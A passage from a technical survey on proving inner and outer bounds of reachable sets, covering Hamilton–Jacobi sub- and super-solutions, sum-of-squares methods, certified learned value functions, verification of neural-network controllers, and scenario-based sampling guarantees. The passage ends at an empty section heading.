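Suppose a smooth function $J$ is at least as large as the score at the final time, and the left side of the Hamilton–Jacobi equation is never positive for $J$. A controller that always picks the best control for $J$ then keeps $J$ from increasing, whatever the disturbance does. If $J \le 0$ at the start, then $J \le 0$ at the end, so the final score is also zero or less and the system is in the target. Such a $J$ is called a *super-solution*, and it lies above $V$, so the states with $J \le 0$ form an inner bound.

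If both inequalities are reversed, $J$ is at most the score at the final time, and the left side of the equation is never negative. The disturbance can then keep $J$ from decreasing and make the system miss the target if $J$ is positive at the start. This $J$, called a *sub-solution*, lies below $V$, and the states with $J \le 0$ form an outer bound.

For the game above, one can write down a function of each kind by hand:

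| Function | Left side of the equation | States with a value of at most 0 at time 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Super-solution $e^{t-1}x^2 - 1$ | $e^{t-1}\lvert x\rvert(\lvert x\rvert - 2)$, never positive on $[-2,2]$ | $[-1.65, 1.65]$ |
| True value function | 0 | $[-2, 2]$ |
| Sub-solution $e^{t-1}(x^2+1) - 2$ | $e^{t-1}(\lvert x\rvert - 1)^2$, never negative | $[-2.11, 2.11]$ |

These two bounds alone are enough to prove that the inner one is at least 78% as wide as the true set. Neither calculation uses a grid or an error estimate.

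The inequality must hold wherever the relevant trajectories go. The super-solution in the table satisfies it only on $[-2,2]$, which is enough because the controller pushes the state towards zero and keeps it in that interval.

### Polynomials and sums of squares

In the table, the sub-solution passes the test because the left side of the equation is a positive number times a square. *Sum-of-squares optimisation* automates this kind of argument by searching for a polynomial that makes the expression in the inequality a sum of squares, and therefore never negative. The search is a convex problem, so standard solvers can handle it. If the inequality needs to hold only where some polynomial $h$ is non-negative, it is enough that the expression minus $h$ times another sum of squares is a sum of squares.

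Jones and Peet use this method to find a polynomial sub-solution and super-solution together, minimizing the integral of their difference over a chosen region. This integral bounds the total error of each function because the true value function lies between them. It does not directly bound the distance between the two sets, since a small difference in value can move the edge of a set a long way where the functions are nearly flat.

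Jones and Peet tested the method on systems with two state variables. For the Van der Pol oscillator, a standard nonlinear example, polynomials of degree 4 bounded the set reachable after one second from a disc of radius 1. For a disc rotating about the origin for five seconds, raising the degree from 3 to 4 visibly tightened both bounds. They describe the distance between the bounds as negligible, but they support this only with plots and report no measured distances or solution times.

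These two tests have no free input. With an input, the outer bound still works as intended, but the inner bound becomes much more conservative. The reachable set contains the states from which *some* input reaches the target, but Jones and Peet require the super-solution's inequality to hold for *every* input. Their inner bound can therefore include only states that reach the target under every input.

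One of their examples shows how loose this can make the bound. Let $\dot{x} = xu$ with $u$ in $[-1,1]$, a horizon of one second and the final value of $x$ as the score. From $x = 1$, the best input lowers the score to 0.37, while the worst raises it to 2.72. Every super-solution that satisfies their condition must be at least 2.72 there, so raising the degree cannot close the gap to 0.37.

In another example, the inner bound must be empty. The target is a disc of radius 1 whose centre is 1.5 units from the origin, and the input can rotate the state about the origin by up to one radian in either direction. A state that lands in the disc under both extreme inputs would need to be in two discs of radius 1 with centres 2.52 units apart, which do not overlap. Jones and Peet plot only the outer bound for this case.

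The amount of computation depends mainly on the number of variables and the degree. The solver represents each sum of squares by a matrix with one row for every product of variables up to half the degree. At degree 8, time and two state variables need 35 rows, and time and twelve state variables need 2,380. A grid grows far faster, and with 100 points per variable it would need $10^{24}$ points for twelve variables. The growth of the matrices still restricts high degrees to small systems. Solvers use floating-point arithmetic, so a strict proof requires a separate check that the polynomials they return satisfy the inequalities.

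### Regions of attraction

Related work computes the *region of attraction* of a target, the set of states from which the system can reach the target at a given time without leaving an allowed region. Henrion and Korda (2012), in *Convex computation of the region of attraction of polynomial control systems*, start from the trajectories instead of the value function. They describe a trajectory by how long it spends in each part of the state space, called its *occupation measure*. The law of motion is then a linear equation in this measure, even if the system is nonlinear.

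Henrion and Korda ask how much initial mass, with a density of at most 1 everywhere, can travel to the target without leaving the allowed region. The maximum is reached by filling the whole region of attraction with density 1, so this mass equals the region's volume. Solving versions of this problem with polynomials of increasing degree gives outer bounds that converge to the region. If a controller can only steer fully left or fully right, the method idealises it by also allowing an average of the two, which a real controller can only approach by switching very fast.

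Korda, Henrion and Jones (2012), in *Inner approximations of the region of attraction for polynomial dynamical systems*, obtain inner bounds by applying the same method to the complement. They treat systems without control. A state is bad if its trajectory touches the edge of the allowed region or misses the target at the final time. The solver looks for two polynomials, $v(t,x)$ and $w(x)$, with these properties:

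- $v$ never increases along a trajectory.
- $v$ is at least 0 on the edge of the allowed region, and at the final time it is at least 0 outside the target.
- $w$ is at least $v(0,x) + 1$ and never negative.

A bad trajectory ends where $v \ge 0$. Since $v$ never increases along it, $v \ge 0$ at the start too, so $w \ge 1$ at every bad state. The states with $w < 1$ therefore form an inner bound on the region of attraction.

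The solver minimizes the integral of $w$. This integral is never less than the volume of the bad states, so every solution also gives a lower bound on the volume of the region of attraction, while the outer method gives an upper bound. As the degree rises, the integral converges to the volume of the bad states, but the convergence results don't establish which degree is enough for a given accuracy.

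For systems with control, Korda, Jones and Henrion (2013), in *Controller design and region of attraction estimation for nonlinear dynamical systems*, avoid the difficulty with "every input". They compute an outer bound for all allowed controls, extract a polynomial control rule from it, and then compute an inner bound for the system that follows this rule. With the rule fixed, no input remains, and if the rule succeeds from a state, then some control succeeds from that state. Under mild conditions, the inner bounds are also controlled invariant, which a shield requires. The extracted rule may be worse than the best one, which adds another source of the gap between the inner and outer bounds.

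### A grid with bounds on every cell

Tabbara and colleagues keep the grid but compute two numbers for each cell, a lower and an upper bound on the value of every state in it. Their systems move in steps, $x_{k+1} = f(x_k, u_k)$, without a disturbance. The controller tries to stay out of a failure set, where the score $l$ is zero or less. The value function satisfies

$$V(x) = \min\Bigl\{\, l(x),\ \gamma \max_u V\bigl(f(x,u)\bigr) \Bigr\},$$

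where the discount factor $\gamma$ is a number below 1.

The method needs a limit on how fast the score can change with the state. If the score changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance, it differs from its value at the centre of a cell by at most $L$ times the cell's radius. In the example of the missing obstacle, the cell from 0 to 0.3 has a score of 0.05 at its centre and a radius of 0.15. With $L = 1$, the score in the cell lies between −0.10 and 0.20, so the method leaves the cell undecided instead of declaring it clear.

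To bound the value function, the software finds all the cells that each control might lead to from any state in a cell $s$. The lower bound assumes that the system always lands in the worst of these cells $s'$, and the upper bound assumes the best:

$$\underline{V}(s) = \min\Bigl\{\underline{l}(s),\ \gamma\max_u \min_{s'} \underline{V}(s')\Bigr\}, \qquad \overline{V}(s) = \min\Bigl\{\overline{l}(s),\ \gamma\max_u \max_{s'} \overline{V}(s')\Bigr\}.$$

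The software starts from the bounds on the score and applies these formulas repeatedly. The numbers only decrease, so stopping early leaves the upper bound valid but can leave the lower bound too high. Tabbara and colleagues correct for this by subtracting $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ from the lower bound, where $\delta$ is the largest drop in the last round. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\delta = 0.001$, the correction is 0.009.

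The method classifies a cell as safe if its lower bound is positive and unsafe if its upper bound is zero or less. It splits every other cell in half along its longest side and repeats the calculation. In the obstacle example, splitting the cell from 0 to 0.3 proves that the half from 0.15 to 0.3 is clear. Splitting the remaining half proves that the interval from 0 to 0.075 lies in the obstacle and leaves only 0.075 to 0.15 undecided. Any cells still undecided at the end count as unsafe, which gives an outer bound on the doomed states.

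Both case studies have three state variables. In one, a car moves at constant speed and steers around a circular obstacle. In the other, an aircraft steers to avoid another aircraft, and the state is their relative position and heading. After about 20 rounds of splitting, small cells lined the boundary between safe and unsafe states, and much larger cells covered the rest. The calculations ran on a laptop. The time per round grew almost in proportion to the number of cells, which grew exponentially from round to round.

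Two simplifications limit what these results prove about a real car. The calculation allows only three steering settings, while the car can also use any setting in between. Having more options can't make the car less safe, so a "safe" result carries over, but a cell classified as unsafe may contain states from which finer steering would save the car. The calculation also checks the car only at moments up to half a second apart, between which it can travel half a unit. Covering the time between checks requires an extra margin, like the one by which Kaynama and colleagues shrink the safe set.

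The discount also makes the "safe" verdicts depend on the values that the software assigns beyond the edge of the grid. The equation requires a positive value to grow by a factor of at least $1/\gamma$ at each step. That cannot continue forever inside the grid, because the score is bounded there. The exact value is therefore never positive for a car that can stay safe only by circling inside the grid, and a positive value can arise only from trajectories that leave it. Setting $\gamma = 1$ would remove this problem. It would also make the correction unnecessary, because on a finite grid the numbers would then stop changing after a finite number of rounds.

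### Learned value functions

A neural network can represent a value function without a grid. DeepReach, a method from 2021, trains a network $V_\theta$ by sampling states and times and penalising the *residual*, the amount by which the network fails to satisfy the Hamilton–Jacobi equation. A low average residual at the samples does not guarantee accuracy at the points in between, so some researchers check learned functions with random tests, which give a probabilistic guarantee.

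Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, turn a proved limit on the residual into a proved pair of bounds. Suppose the network differs from the correct score by at most $\varepsilon_1$ at the final time $T$, and its residual is at most $\varepsilon_2$ everywhere. Then

$$V_\theta(t,x) - \varepsilon \ \le\ V(t,x)\ \le\ V_\theta(t,x) + \varepsilon, \qquad \varepsilon = \varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2\,(T-t).$$

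This follows from the inequalities above. Subtracting $\varepsilon_2(T-t)$ from the network raises its time derivative by $\varepsilon_2$, which makes the left side of the equation non-negative everywhere. Subtracting $\varepsilon_1$ as well puts the function below the score at the final time, so the result is a sub-solution. Adding both terms instead gives a super-solution. The states with $V_\theta \le -\varepsilon$ therefore form an inner bound, and those with $V_\theta \le \varepsilon$ form an outer bound.

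To prove the limits, Solanki and colleagues write the network as a formula and pass it to dReal, a solver that searches for a state and time at which the residual exceeds the limit. If dReal reports that none exists, the limit holds throughout the region. If it finds a counterexample, which may be a false alarm caused by dReal's finite precision, they train the network further near that point and try again.

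Their test system was the double integrator, a vehicle whose acceleration is the control, with two state variables and a horizon of one second. The network had a single hidden layer of 16 neurons. They lowered the tolerance $\varepsilon$ by 10% after each success:

| Tolerance $\varepsilon$ | Result | Solver time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | proved | 1,367 s |
| 0.27 | counterexample | 22 s |
| 0.27, after 181 s of further training | proved | 2,735 s |
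| 0.243 | proved | 5,537 s |
| 0.219 | counterexample | 237 s |

Further training could not bring the loss below the last tolerance, so 0.243 was the best proved value. This margin is wide compared with the initial disc's score, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 - 0.5$, which has a minimum of −0.5. Shifting that score by 0.243 would enlarge or shrink the disc's area by almost half. Solanki and colleagues plot only the outer bound. Networks can learn value functions for systems with many more variables, but larger networks produce longer formulas, which limits the size of the networks dReal can check.

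### The offset argument

Solanki, El-Hajj and colleagues (2026), in *Certifying Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Learned via Reinforcement Learning*, extend this approach to networks trained by reinforcement learning. They use a different value function. The system pays a cost $h$ that is zero outside the target and can be negative inside it, and future costs count for less at a rate $\lambda$. The controller minimises the total, so the value $W$ is negative exactly when the controller can enter the target. With no time limit, it satisfies

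$$\lambda W(x) = h(x) + \min_u\, \nabla W(x)\cdot f(x,u).$$

Adding a constant $c$ to $W$ raises the left side by $\lambda c$ and leaves the right side unchanged, because the gradient is the same. If a network $\hat{W}$ has a residual of at most $\rho$ everywhere, lowering it by $\rho/\lambda$ therefore gives a sub-solution, and raising it by $\rho/\lambda$ gives a super-solution. The true value lies between the two, so the network's error is at most $\rho/\lambda$. Unlike CARe's limit, this limit does not grow with the horizon, because the discount reduces the effect of errors far in the future.

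The paper also bounds the network's error using single time steps of length $\sigma$, which suits reinforcement learning. If recomputing the network's value from its value one step later changes it by at most $\varsigma$, the error is at most $\varsigma/(1-e^{-\lambda\sigma})$. With $\lambda = 1$ and steps of 0.05 seconds, this bound is about $20\varsigma$.

The experiment again used the double integrator. The network had two hidden layers of 40 neurons each, and dReal proved a residual of at most 0.1 for positions and speeds between −2.5 and 2.5. With $\lambda = 1$, the value error is therefore also at most 0.1. A separate grid calculation differed from the network by about 0.01, so the network was probably much more accurate than the proven bound guarantees.

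The inner bound contains the states with $\hat{W} < -0.1$, and the outer bound contains those with $\hat{W} \le 0.1$. Every state is in the outer bound because the cost is never positive, so the true value is at most 0 and the network's value is at most 0.1. CARe avoids this because its score is positive outside the target.

The inner bound is informative but leaves out states that take long to reach the target. The cost in this experiment is never below −0.5, so a state that needs $s$ seconds to enter the target has a value of at least $-0.5e^{-s}$. If $s$ is more than about 1.6, this is above −0.1, so even a perfect network would leave the state out of the inner bound. A smaller $\lambda$ would raise this limit, to 16 seconds for $\lambda = 0.1$ with the same residual, but the network would have to fit values up to ten times as large to the same tolerance.

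A residual check on a bounded region also does not cover what happens when a trajectory leaves the region. Suppose a system has no control, drifts to the right at speed 1 and has no target anywhere to the right of 0. With $\lambda = 1$, the equation on the interval from 0 to 1 is $W = W'$. The function $-e^{x-1}$ satisfies it with zero residual and takes values between −1 and −0.37 there. By the sign test, every state in the interval would wrongly count as able to reach a target.

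To rule this out, either the relevant trajectories must be unable to leave the region, or the proof must bound the values on its edge. The one-step version in the 2026 paper assumes that no control can take the state out of the region. The version in the experiment does not assume this, and a double integrator at position 2.5 with positive speed leaves the region at once. The inner bound is therefore proved only for states from which the control rule implied by the network keeps the system inside. CARe has the same limitation, but only for states close enough to the edge to cross it within the method's finite horizon.

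## What can be proved when the controller is a neural network?

Software can prove inner and outer bounds on the reachable sets of a physical system controlled by a trained neural network, but so far only for small systems. Published inner bounds cover systems with up to six state variables and networks with up to about 1,000 neurons. Forward inner bounds come from bounds on derivatives, as they do for other smooth systems. Backward inner bounds are easier to prove because the controller is fixed, so an ordinary outer bound on the forward motion is enough.

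### The loop

At each step, the network takes the state as its input and outputs a control, and the physical system moves to a new state, which becomes the next input. Akinwande and colleagues write this as

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + \bigl(F(x_k) + u(x_k) + \varepsilon_k\bigr)\,\delta,$$

where $F$ describes the physics, $u$ is the network, $\varepsilon_k$ is a disturbance and $\delta$ is the length of the step. The network consists of layers of *neurons*. Each neuron forms a weighted sum of its inputs, adds a constant and applies an *activation function*. A common choice, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Others, such as the hyperbolic tangent, are smooth curves. A proof about this formula covers only the ends of the steps, which are 0.1 or 0.2 seconds apart in their tests.

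Bounding the network and the physics separately can give very loose results. Suppose the next state is $x + u(x)$ and the network computes $u(x) = -x$. Every state in $[-1,1]$ then moves to 0. A tool that uses only the bounds $x, u \in [-1,1]$ computes $[-2,2]$ as the range of next states. Accurate tools therefore track how the control depends on the state.

### Why running a network backwards is hard

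Suppose a controller has a single ReLU neuron and outputs $u(x) = -2\max(0,\, x-1)$, and the next state is again $x + u(x)$. States up to 1 stay where they are, and a state $x$ above 1 moves to $2-x$. If the goal is $[0, 0.5]$, the states that reach it in one step form two separate intervals, $[0, 0.5]$ and $[1.5, 2]$.

There are two pieces because the neuron is either active or inactive, and each case has its own linear formula. A network with 100 ReLU neurons has up to $2^{100}$ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Most never occur, but each one that does can add a piece to the backward set.

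*Reachable Polyhedral Marching (RPM)* (Vincent and Schwager, 2022) computes exact forward and backward sets by listing these regions one at a time. The tool can stop as soon as it finds an unsafe region. The paper tests it on learned models of a pendulum and an oscillator and on networks for ACAS Xu, an aircraft collision-avoidance system. The number of regions limits this approach for larger networks. *A New Strategy for Verifying Reach-Avoid Specifications in Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Katz and colleagues, 2026) notes that no scalable algorithm solves the backward problem directly, and approximates it instead.

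### Forward bounds from derivatives

In *RINO*, a 2022 paper on a tool of the same name, Goubault and Putot apply their mean-value method to systems with a network in the loop. The network is another differentiable function inside the equation. RINO uses affine arithmetic for both the physical state and the neurons, so it tracks how they depend on each other. Weighted sums are exact in this arithmetic, and only the activation functions add error. Their derivatives are easy to enclose; the derivative of $\tanh$, for example, is $1 - \tanh^2$.

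A one-neuron controller gives the closed loop $x_{k+1} = x_k - 0.5\tanh(x_k)$, with the state starting in $[0.9, 1.1]$. The centre of this interval moves to 0.619 in one step. The derivative of $\tanh$ lies between 0.359 and 0.487 on the interval, so the derivative of the closed loop lies between 0.757 and 0.820. Multiplying these last two values by the interval's radius of 0.1 gives the radii of an inner bound, about $[0.544, 0.695]$, and an outer bound, about $[0.537, 0.701]$. The exact set is $[0.542, 0.700]$.

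The table gives some of the results for longer runs. The ratios use RINO's own outer bound as the reference set.

| System (state variables) | Final time | Inner width divided by outer width, for each variable | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain car, discrete steps (2) | 75 steps | 0.51, 0.50 | 35 s |
| ACC, two cars (6) | 5 s | 1, 1, 1, 0.74, none, none | 6 s |
| TORA, an actuated cart (4) | 5 s | 0.49, 0.70, none, none | 1.6 s |
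| B4 (3) | 1 s | none, 0.58, none | 0.1 s |
| B5 (3) | 2 s | none | 2.7 s |

The perfect scores in the ACC row are less impressive than they look because the first three variables describe the car in front, whose motion does not depend on the network. For the car the network drives, RINO found an inner bound on position but not on speed or acceleration.

Shorter time steps did not help on B1, the controlled oscillator for which RINO proves that the first variable can exceed its limit of 1. With a step of 0.05, the inner bound at the final time was about a quarter as wide as the outer bound. With a step of 0.01, the outer bound was 1.8 times as wide as with the longer step, and the inner bound vanished. More steps can add more error, as with the wrapping effect.

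RINO was 39 to 501 times faster than Verisig 2.0 and 9 to 215 times faster than ReachNN*, although those two tools compute only outer bounds. Its outer bounds were about as tight as Verisig 2.0's and mostly much tighter than ReachNN*'s. It doesn't accept ReLU networks, because a ReLU has no derivative at zero. Goubault and Putot expect that extending the method to ReLUs would loosen the bounds. If a neuron's input may be on either side of zero, its slope may be anywhere between 0 and 1, and such a wide range quickly weakens an inner bound.

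### Backward inner bounds without an existence theorem

A backward inner bound for a fixed controller may contain only states that must reach the goal. A box of states qualifies if an outer bound on the states reached from it lies inside the goal, so the proof needs no existence theorem. Finding a large box that passes this test is the difficult part.

*BURNS* (Sidrane and Tumova, 2024) starts from sampled states that reach the goal in simulation. For each sample, it looks for the nearest state that might miss the goal. All states closer than that must reach the goal, so they form a box inside the backward set. The union of these boxes is the inner bound. In the one-neuron example with goal $[0,0.5]$, the sample 0.2 gives the box $[0, 0.4]$ and the sample 1.7 gives $[1.5, 1.9]$. Together they cover 80% of the backward set.

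The search for the nearest failure is a *mixed-integer linear program*, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. Each ReLU gets a variable that is 1 if the neuron is active and 0 otherwise. The program replaces the nonlinear physics with piecewise-linear upper and lower bounds, so it allows some trajectories that the real system cannot follow. These extra trajectories can only bring the nearest failure closer and make the box smaller. The proof also assumes that the solver finds the nearest failure. If it stopped early at a more distant one, the box could be too large.

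Sidrane and Tumova tested the method on a robot moving in a plane, with a network of three layers of 10 neurons. They computed seven steps backwards from a rectangular goal:

| Samples per step | Total time | Share of the true set covered, step 1 | Share covered, step 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3.1 min | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| 15 | 8.5 min | 0.85 | 0.64 |
| 25 | 13.2 min | 0.96 | 0.80 |

They estimated the shares from 10,000 random points per step. With 15 or 25 samples, but not with 5, the boxes were enough to prove that the robot reaches the goal from a particular starting square. The programs grow with every step, and the seventh step alone took more than half of the total time.

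### Three ways to choose a box

Akinwande and colleagues begin with an outer bound on the states that may reach the target. A solver finds the smallest and largest values of each variable among states in the operating domain whose next state can lie in the target, and these values define a box. The algorithm then uses this box as the new domain, where its approximations of the physics are tighter, and repeats the calculation until the box stops shrinking noticeably.

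They compared these boxes with those of HyBreach-MILP, a method from *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022). Their benchmarks were TORA, a unicycle model of a car with four state variables, and an aircraft attitude controller with six state variables. All runs covered five steps, and the table shows the volumes for the smallest network on each benchmark.

| Benchmark | HyBreach-MILP | Repeatedly refined boxes |
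|---|---|---|
| TORA | 0.144 in 1.1 s | 0.042 in 5.2 s |
| Unicycle | 1,840 in 5,501 s | 40 in 1,898 s |
| Attitude | 373,000 in 1,872 s | 125 in 1,166 s |

On the attitude benchmark, the HyBreach-MILP box fills 63% of the operating domain, so it rules out little. The box is this large partly because HyBreach-MILP often reached the limit of 900 seconds per solver call. The solver then returns the best bound it has proved so far, which is valid but loose.

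To get an inner bound, the algorithm looks for a smaller box within the outer one. Akinwande and colleagues offer three procedures:

- SHARP keeps the centre of the outer box and shrinks each side until the forward check succeeds.
- CRISP samples points in the outer box, tests where each one leads, and fits the largest possible box into the convex hull of the successes.
- CLEAN uses the same samples but looks for the largest box that contains no failures.

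SHARP runs the forward check on every box it tries, while CRISP and CLEAN run it on their finished candidate. If the candidate fails, it becomes the new outer box and the search restarts, up to ten times. The proof depends only on the forward check, so unlucky samples can lead to a small box or none, but not to an incorrect one.

The one-neuron example shows how SHARP, CRISP and CLEAN differ. The outer box around the two intervals is $[0,2]$. SHARP fails because every box around the centre contains 1, which stays at 1 and misses the goal. CRISP also fails, because the convex hull of the successes is all of $[0,2]$. CLEAN can find a box close to $[0,0.5]$ or $[1.5,2]$. This box may extend slightly past the true edge, into the space between the last success and the first failure, so the software can sample the candidate again and trim it before the forward check. Akinwande and colleagues say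 that backward sets this irregular are uncommon in practice.

They then compared the three procedures with their own implementation of BURNS. The table shows the volumes of the inner sets, in units of 0.0001, for the medium-sized networks.

| Benchmark (hidden layers × neurons) | BURNS | SHARP | CRISP | CLEAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TORA (3 × 100) | 6.35 in 33 s | 0.19 in 7 s | 3.82 in 9 s | 0.02 in 7 s |
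| Unicycle (1 × 500) | none in 1,524 s | 59 in 126 s | 343 in 117 s | 147 in 36 s |
| Attitude (3 × 64) | failed | 1.31 in 18,528 s | 6.68 in 5,724 s | 4.47 in 14,280 s |

BURNS did best on TORA, where its sets were 1.2 to 1.7 times as large as CRISP's, depending on the network. It found no inner set with positive volume on the other two benchmarks. One reason is that it samples the whole operating domain, and even 50 million samples were too few for the attitude problem. If the true backward set there were no larger than CRISP's box, only about one in 900 million random points from the domain would land in it. The other procedures sample only the outer box, which is thousands of times smaller than the domain.

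A volume of 0.000668 in six dimensions corresponds to an average width of about 0.3 per variable, compared with 1 for the goal. We can't determine from this how much of the true set the box covers. We also can't compare the outer and inner volumes, because the outer sets are computed backward from the obstacle and the inner sets from the goal.

Network size made little difference to CRISP's running time on the attitude benchmark. CRISP took 5,297 seconds with 32 neurons per layer, 5,724 with 64 and 5,401 with 128.

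### Joining the two directions

To prove that the system reaches its goal, FaBRIC, the full method, uses the inner boxes for the backward half of the proof and checks that the outer bound on the forward set fits inside the inner box where the two directions meet. To prove that the system avoids an obstacle, it checks that none of the forward sets touches the obstacle and that the last one does not touch the outer bounds on the states that may hit the obstacle within the remaining steps.

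The backward part is short because each backward step needs more computation than a forward one. Akinwande and colleagues used 15 forward and 5 backward steps for TORA, 47 and 3 for the unicycle, and 8 and 2 for the attitude benchmark, with a limit of 600 seconds per solver call. The table shows the results for the largest networks, which have 3 × 200, 1 × 1,000 and 3 × 128 neurons.

| Benchmark | Forward analysis alone, both properties | FaBRIC, reaching the goal | FaBRIC, avoiding the obstacle |
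|---|---|---|---|
| TORA | 3.3 s | 16.7 s | 8.9 s |
| Unicycle | 2,928 s | 385 s | 409 s |
| Attitude | 7,223 s | 10,659 s | 4,182 s |

A single forward run checks both properties, while FaBRIC needs a separate run for each. When both runs are counted, FaBRIC is 3.7 times faster than forward analysis on the unicycle, but it takes about twice as long on the attitude benchmark and almost eight times as long on TORA. It helps most when the horizon is long and forward analysis is slow. The speedup was only 2.2 to 2.3 times for the two smaller unicycle networks.

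### Hamilton–Jacobi analysis of a network

Set-based methods pay for the wrapping effect at every step. Lin, Pinto and Bansal (2025), in *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis*, avoid it by computing a value function on a grid. Their framework, RoVer-CoRe, also allows for errors in the state that the controller receives. If $\pi$ is the controller, $e$ the error and $d$ the disturbance, the closed loop is

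$$\dot{x} = f\bigl(x,\ \pi(x+e),\ d\bigr).$$

The controller is fixed, so $e$ and $d$ are the only free inputs, and the analysis assumes that both do their worst.

The Hamilton–Jacobi equation requires the worst error at every state, which is hard to find for a network. Lin and colleagues therefore use α,β-CROWN, a program that bounds a network's outputs, to find an interval containing every control the network could output at that state. They then assume the control takes the worst value in the interval. This enlarges the computed set of unsafe states, so the states outside it are safe if the equation is solved exactly. In practice, grid error keeps the result from being a strict proof.

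Lin and colleagues compute only this outer bound on the unsafe states. Using the *best* control value in each interval would give an inner bound, again apart from the grid error, because a state that fails even with the best control must also fail with the real network.

In one case study, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre of a runway. A network estimates the aircraft's position and heading from the images, and a simple formula turns the estimates into a steering command. Lin and colleagues measured the network's errors on simulated images. They found that the aircraft stays on the runway for 20 seconds if the network's errors stay within a range that covers 99.68% of those measured. The guarantee does not apply to images that cause larger errors.

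One experiment compared the conservatism of RoVer-CoRe and the set-based tool NNV 2.0 on a rover that must avoid a round obstacle. The controller was a ReLU network with two layers of 128 neurons. The measured position could be wrong by up to 0.5 metres along each axis, and the measured heading by up to 0.1 radians.

| Horizon | Unsafe volume, RoVer-CoRe | Unsafe volume, NNV 2.0 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
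| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.86 |
| 1.0 s | 39.9 | 94.9 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.79 |
| 2.0 s | 82.8 | 260.9 | 3.15 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.17 |

Lin and colleagues attribute the growing ratio to errors that build up step by step in NNV. However, both volumes include the obstacle, which accounts for 19.7 units of each (its area of $\pi$ times the $2\pi$ possible headings). Without it, NNV's volume is 3.6 to 4.1 times RoVer-CoRe's at every horizon, with no upward trend. So NNV is much more conservative from the start, and the ratio grows mainly because the obstacle's share of the total shrinks.

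NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while RoVer-CoRe took about 27 seconds on one graphics processor. NNV has a tighter mode that doesn't enclose the set in a box after each step. With this mode, its unsafe volume was still 2.04 times as large as RoVer-CoRe's at a one-second horizon, and going much further needed too much computation.

### What sizes are in reach

Tools can now compute outer bounds for some systems with twelve state variables. *Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) presents CLIPPER, which bounds the whole loop on a graphics processor and splits the problem into smaller cases when the bounds are too loose. On twelve benchmark problems from a 2025 competition, it computed reachable sets for the four whose specifications are false and proved six of the other eight. It handled a twelve-variable airplane in 15 seconds but failed on a twelve-variable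 quadrotor and on a spacecraft-docking problem with only four variables, so a problem's difficulty does not depend only on its number of variables.

On the competition's unicycle problem, CLIPPER took 79 seconds, while OvertPoly, the forward method that FaBRIC builds on, took 3,941. A forward run with CLIPPER might therefore be faster than FaBRIC on problems where FaBRIC now has the advantage. But FaBRIC's backward procedures rely on forward checks, so a faster checker could speed them up too.

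Inner bounds remain limited to smaller systems. CRISP took about an hour and a half for five steps of the attitude benchmark, which has six variables. Akinwande and colleagues write that their inner-set methods are still sensitive to the number of dimensions. Lin and colleagues tested RoVer-CoRe, which needs a grid, only on systems with three state variables.

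## What can simulation and random sampling guarantee?

Simulation works on systems far larger than those in the last section, and it needs only a program or machine that can be run many times, not equations. From enough random trajectories, one can construct a set that, with high confidence, contains the endpoints of nearly all further trajectories sampled the same way. This set is generally neither an inner nor an outer bound. Bounding its distance from the true reachable set requires smoothness assumptions, and the number of samples needed then grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

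### Points, hulls and high-probability sets

Simulated end states are reachable, apart from numerical error, so a finite set of them is an inner bound, but it has zero volume. To get a region, people enclose the points in a shape, and what they can prove then depends on the shape they choose.

The *convex hull* of the cloud, the smallest convex set that contains it, is an inner bound if the true reachable set is convex, as it is for linear systems with convex initial and input sets. If the true set is not convex, the hull can include unreachable states. *Data-driven Reachability using Christoffel Functions and Conformal Prediction* (Tebjou, Frehse and Chamroukhi, 2023) uses a test set of four squares, each 2 units wide, with gaps of 2 units between neighbours. With many samples, the hull nearly fills a square of area 36, of which only 16 is reachable.

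Other methods compute a set in which the next random trajectory will very probably end. Take $\dot{x} = w$ again, with $w$ between −0.1 and 0.1, but start from exactly 0. After ten seconds the reachable set is $[-1, 1]$. Suppose a simulator picks a new random $w$ every hundredth of a second. The random values mostly cancel, and the final state has a standard deviation of 0.018. A million runs will very probably all end between −0.1 and 0.1. That interval predicts the next random run well, but it covers only a tenth of the reachable set, since a constant $w$ of 0.1 takes the state to 1.

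### The scenario theorem

*On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability* (Liu, Tabbara and colleagues, 2026) traces many of these guarantees to the *scenario approach*, which Calafiore and Campi introduced to control design in 2006. The scenario approach replaces infinitely many constraints with a random sample of them. For example, one computes the smallest box that contains $N$ sampled end states instead of the smallest box that contains every end state. With $n$ state variables, this means choosing $2n$ numbers, the lower and upper ends of each side.

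In 2008 Campi and Garatti proved a sharp version of the theorem, which covers any convex optimisation problem of this kind. Suppose there are $d$ numbers to choose and the $N$ samples are independent. Then the chance that a new sample violates the solution exceeds $\varepsilon$ with probability at most

$$\sum_{i=0}^{d-1}\binom{N}{i}\varepsilon^i(1-\varepsilon)^{N-i}.$$

To keep this below a chosen $\beta$, it is enough to take

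$$N \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\beta} + d\right).$$

Once the box is drawn, $\varepsilon$ limits the share of future random trajectories that end outside it, and $\beta$ is the risk that the $N$ samples were so unrepresentative that this limit fails. For a box in two variables, $d = 4$. With $\varepsilon$ = 1% and $\beta$ equal to one in a million, the formula gives 3,564 samples. Lowering $\beta$ to one in a billion raises this only to 4,945, but lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.1% instead raises it to 35,632.

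Ren and colleagues used boxes around 1,000 simulated end states as reference sets. The theorem also applies to these boxes if the samples were random and independent. With two state variables, such a box misses at most 1% of the probability, with 99% confidence. With twelve variables, the limit rises to about 4% at the same confidence. Neither figure limits how far outside the box the missed states lie.

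The percentages depend on the sampling distribution. If the initial states actually follow that distribution, $\varepsilon$ is a risk in operation. Often the distribution is only a way to choose test cases, and then $\varepsilon$ describes the test rather than the risk in operation.

### Sets drawn by a polynomial

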